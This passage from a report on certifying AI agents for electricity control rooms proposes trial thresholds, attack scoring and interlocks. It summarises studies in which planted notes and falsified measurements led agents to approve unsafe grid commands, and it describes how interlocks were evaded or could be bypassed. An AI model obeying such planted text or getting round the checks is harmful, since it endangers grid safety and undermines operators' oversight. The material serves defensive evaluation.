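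| Pass criterion | Each attack on the model that would score below 20 points fails in 6,000 independent trials | AI Act Article 9 requires thresholds chosen in advance; no rule gives a number |
| Retesting | All behaviour tests after new weights, tools, data sources or command types; the affected tests after edits to prompts or filters; a new vulnerability analysis every year | EUCC rules on major changes; ETSI EN 304 223 on major updates; no public scheme requires the yearly analysis |

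The construction uses AVA_VAN.4 because AVA_VAN.3, where level "high" begins, would not cover ENISA's own 17-point example of an attacker at that level.

The laboratory also needs a rule for when an attack that succeeds occasionally counts as working. Suppose the agent disconnects a data source after 20 suspicious entries, giving an attacker 20 attempts. If 6,000 trials produce no success, the success rate is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is at most about 1%. If one trial succeeds, the laboratory needs about 9,500 trials in total to support the same limit.

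Running the trials is cheap. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested Claude models as agents for a distribution grid for 0.2 to 7.8 US cents per episode. At those prices, 6,000 trials would cost $12 to about $470. Most of the money would pay skilled people to devise the attacks and build a realistic simulation.

Xia's method for testing adapted attacks would also suit a laboratory. Xia developed the attacks on one set of cases, then tested them unchanged on new cases, which prevents testers from tuning an attack to the cases they report. Each trial should also start from a different state of the grid.

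Operators can't review thousands of plans for a test. The laboratory would therefore record a failure whenever a misleading plan reached the approval screen, even if an operator might have noticed the problem. This rule is strict, but a looser one would require guessing how attentive operators will be on a night shift. A smaller exercise with real operators could then show how often they catch such plans.

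For each finding, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a record that runs from the attacker's access to the violated objective and the remedy. If the agent used a tool, the record should include its permissions and any authorisation checks. If the agent proposed a dangerous plan, an operator could then tell whether the fault lay in the model, the filters or an overly broad permission.

### How sector proposals compare

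The proposal closest to this construction comes from the Common Criteria community. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), a session at the International Common Criteria Conference on 1 October, presents a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems. It agrees that the existing standard can accommodate AI, but the profile uses vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to protect AI-specific assets, as the draft EN 18282 defines them, instead of concentrating on attacks against the model itself.

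More laboratories could carry out that kind of evaluation, and it would probably work well against theft of the weights or tampering with the system prompt. It looks weaker for the objective of giving sound advice, because planted text can mislead an agent whose files are intact. A modular profile could solve this by adding a module for behaviour tests.

Aviation has made more progress on learned components in general. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

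In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels, from background analysis (0) to advanced automation (3). The control-room agent would be level 1 when it drafts plans and level 2 when it sends commands under supervision. EASA wants evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, which supports testing what reaches the approval screen.

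The main difference is that aviation assurance starts from safe performance within a declared range of conditions. EASA includes cyber threats, but its paper doesn't grade attackers by skill or resources. A component could perform well in all expected weather and still fail when an attacker chooses its input.

The industry's technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as a draft as of early October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the standard builds on aviation's existing software and hardware guidelines, and applicants should eventually be able to use it to show compliance.

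*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that machine-learning systems in aviation have proved compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. The published examples do not reach levels A and B, which cover more serious failures. The paper also cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. The requirement constructed here likewise combines code inspection, penetration tests and repeated trials.

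Railways are further behind. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for certification frameworks and standards for safety-critical uses and suggests learning from aviation and the car industry. Recent work on AI agents in energy and industrial control seems to consist mostly of simulations and protective software, with no certification scheme yet.

### Can a model, a laboratory and a supplier meet it?

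Perhaps no current model could pass. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions, each with up to ten messages, against a team of five AI operators with different roles in the simulated nuclear plant. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function, depending on which of four leading models ran the team. If each session counts as one attempt, these rates are roughly 170 to 240 times the limit of 0.05%.

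The real gap could be larger or smaller. The test used recorded attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to each model. It also used fixed rules in place of the human who approves important actions, and a person might have stopped some of the attacks.

Xia's results look much better for the model. Three Claude 5.5 models received 174 unsafe requests with falsified measurements, and none of their decisions pushed the simulated grid past its voltage limit. But zero failures in 174 cases can only support an upper limit of 2.1% on the failure rate, about 40 times the proposed limit. The smallest model also approved two of 29 unsafe requests after reading a planted note saying verification was unnecessary.

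If every model fails, the requirement is still useful, because the buyer learns that the agent's advice needs another safeguard. Lowering the threshold until a model passes would only hide the problem. The vendor could instead limit its security claim to approval and permitted commands, which ordinary code can enforce.

In Lee and colleagues' results, about a third of the sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four, so one model's test results are a poor guide to another's weaknesses. Added defences helped some models and made others more vulnerable, which is another reason to test the exact combination of model and defences that the vendor sells. A second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes, but an adaptive attacker could try to deceive both.

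The shortage of qualified laboratories is a practical objection, but probably a temporary one. Authorities could start with the few AI products that can send commands to critical equipment. An authorised conventional laboratory could work with specialists in attacking models and remain responsible for their work. If no competent team is available, the authority should delay the certificate. A weak evaluation at level "high" would be worse than none, because it might lead operators to give the agent more power.

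Many grid operators and vendors also can't obtain the weights of the model they use. The European Commission's rules for composite products would partly solve this, since only one laboratory would need the weights. But the model would first need its own EUCC certificate, and its supplier has little reason to apply unless large customers insist.

A vendor could switch to an open-weight model, which would give both the laboratory and attackers access to the weights. Otherwise, the certification report should state that nobody tested the product with access to the weights, and the certificate should not include the sound-advice objective. The certificate could still cover the approval code, which the vendor wrote and can give to the laboratory.

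### Barring dangerous commands instead of certifying the model

The remaining objection is that certifying the model may be the wrong goal. A company could put an interlock, a separate mechanism that blocks any command outside set limits, between the agent and the control system. If the interlock works and cannot be bypassed, even a fully manipulated model could not get a forbidden command through to the control system.

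An interlock can check a command's predicted effects as well as whether the command is on a permitted list. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built one that calculates how each command would affect the network and blocks any that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid. Xia's version also takes fresh readings from smart meters near the affected equipment, then tries half or a quarter of the change before allowing the rest.

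| Design | What it checks | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylonas and colleagues | Tool list, number of steps, operator's approval | The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models; without them, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it | An operator may approve a harmful plan |
| Rafy | Predicted effect on the network | It released none of 421 unsafe commands, but accepted about 30% when real line ratings were 20% lower than its data | Wrong network data |
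| Xia | Predicted effect, checked against independent meters | It approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under falsified data, against 95% for a check that shared the agent's data | It also rejected 22% of safe requests close to the limit |

Mylonas and colleagues' layer took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request for enforcement. Each approval is valid once, for one user, one session and one exact command, so the agent can't get approval for one switch and then operate another. The layer also takes the numbers on the operator's screen directly from the calculations, not the model's text. This makes approval more meaningful, although the operator may still misjudge a correctly displayed plan.

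Rafy's perfect score calls for more caution. The test used a random generator instead of a language model, set to choose unsafe commands 84% of the time. Rafy also used the same network model to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them, so the result shows only that the software follows its own rules. The 30% figure is more informative for a real grid, where records may be wrong.

Xia explains that such a check can fail if the agent and the interlock rely on the same measurements, because an attacker who falsifies them corrupts the input to both. The simulated attacker controlled the data from solar installations and knew the operator's network model. Ordinary bad-data detection rarely caught the manipulation, and a larger safety margin helped only when it also blocked most or all of the safe requests in the test.

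Independent meters helped a great deal but did not fully solve the problem. When Xia adapted the attacks to the improved interlock, the interlock approved 87% of unsafe requests. Changing how it predicted the voltage reduced this to 20%. Every request in the test was close to the permitted limit, so the interlock would probably approve a smaller share of cruder attacks. The earlier tests had missed the flaw, which is a good reason to test interlocks, as well as models, with adaptive attacks.

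An interlock can still make an attack on the grid much harder. The one-week prompt injection in the earlier example scored only 8 points. Falsifying the measurements as well could plausibly score 30:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months | 7 |
| Expertise | Experts in power systems and in computer intrusion | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | The company's internal network model | 7 |
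| Window of opportunity | Less than a month of access to the data systems | 4 |
| Equipment | A program written for the purpose | 4 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

These ratings are illustrative and could change quickly. If the network model leaked, the total would fall to 23. If somebody also published the program, it would fall to 19, just below the minimum for AVA_VAN.4.

The interlock suits certification much better than a language model does, because an evaluator can test each command type and each limit. The Common Criteria include a requirement for a formal mathematical model of a product's security rules (ADV_SPM.1), and a recent European Union amendment lets evaluations under certain protection profiles keep using that requirement. Writing such a model is realistic for a list of permitted switches, but nobody knows how to write one for sound advice.

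The certificate would not guarantee that the interlock's data are accurate, because a company may build a new line or lower the rating of an old one without changing the interlock's software. Rafy's experiment shows how badly outdated ratings can affect the result. The security target should therefore require the operator to keep the network model up to date, and an independent reviewer should check that it does. The interlock should also record why it refused each command. Patel recommends this for certified products in general, because evaluators otherwise struggle to show that a refusal was made for the right reason.

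Testers would also have to look for ways around the interlock. An agent with a second account on the control system could bypass even the best physics check. An operator could read a blocked plan and carry it out by hand, so the interlock should check manual commands too, or at least warn the operator. Harm could also build up over several steps that each look acceptable, but Rafy tested only one command at a time.

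A certificate should make the check compulsory rather than offer it to the agent as an optional tool, because a manipulated model could skip it. When Xia gave two Claude models the optional tool, they used it in 93% and 100% of episodes, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. But a simple script that never called the check carried out all 52 unsafe requests with falsified data when the check was optional, and none when it was compulsory.

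EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools in aviation organisations, suggesting that a tool may not need qualification if people or systems fully and independently verify its outputs. For the control-room agent, independent verification would have to use data from a separate source, and much of what the agent does can't be fully verified. An interlock can check a command, but it can't detect an alarm that the agent left out of a summary, supply a command that the agent should have proposed, or keep network data confidential.

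The transmission company should therefore keep its ordinary alarm display next to the agent and bar the agent from changing protection relays. It could then concentrate certification on the interlock, the approval code and the accounts. Operators would have to do more by hand, but the company would not need to rely on a model that nobody can yet certify at this level.

The model would still need testing, but the limit for unsafe commands could be less strict. If the interlock lets through 20% of them, as in Xia's adapted attacks, attackers could be allowed to deceive the model in 0.25% of attempts instead of 0.05%. Showing this would take about 1,200 trials without a successful attack, instead of 6,000. The calculation holds only if attacks that deceive the model are no more likely than others to get past the interlock. The original limit would still apply to hidden alarms.
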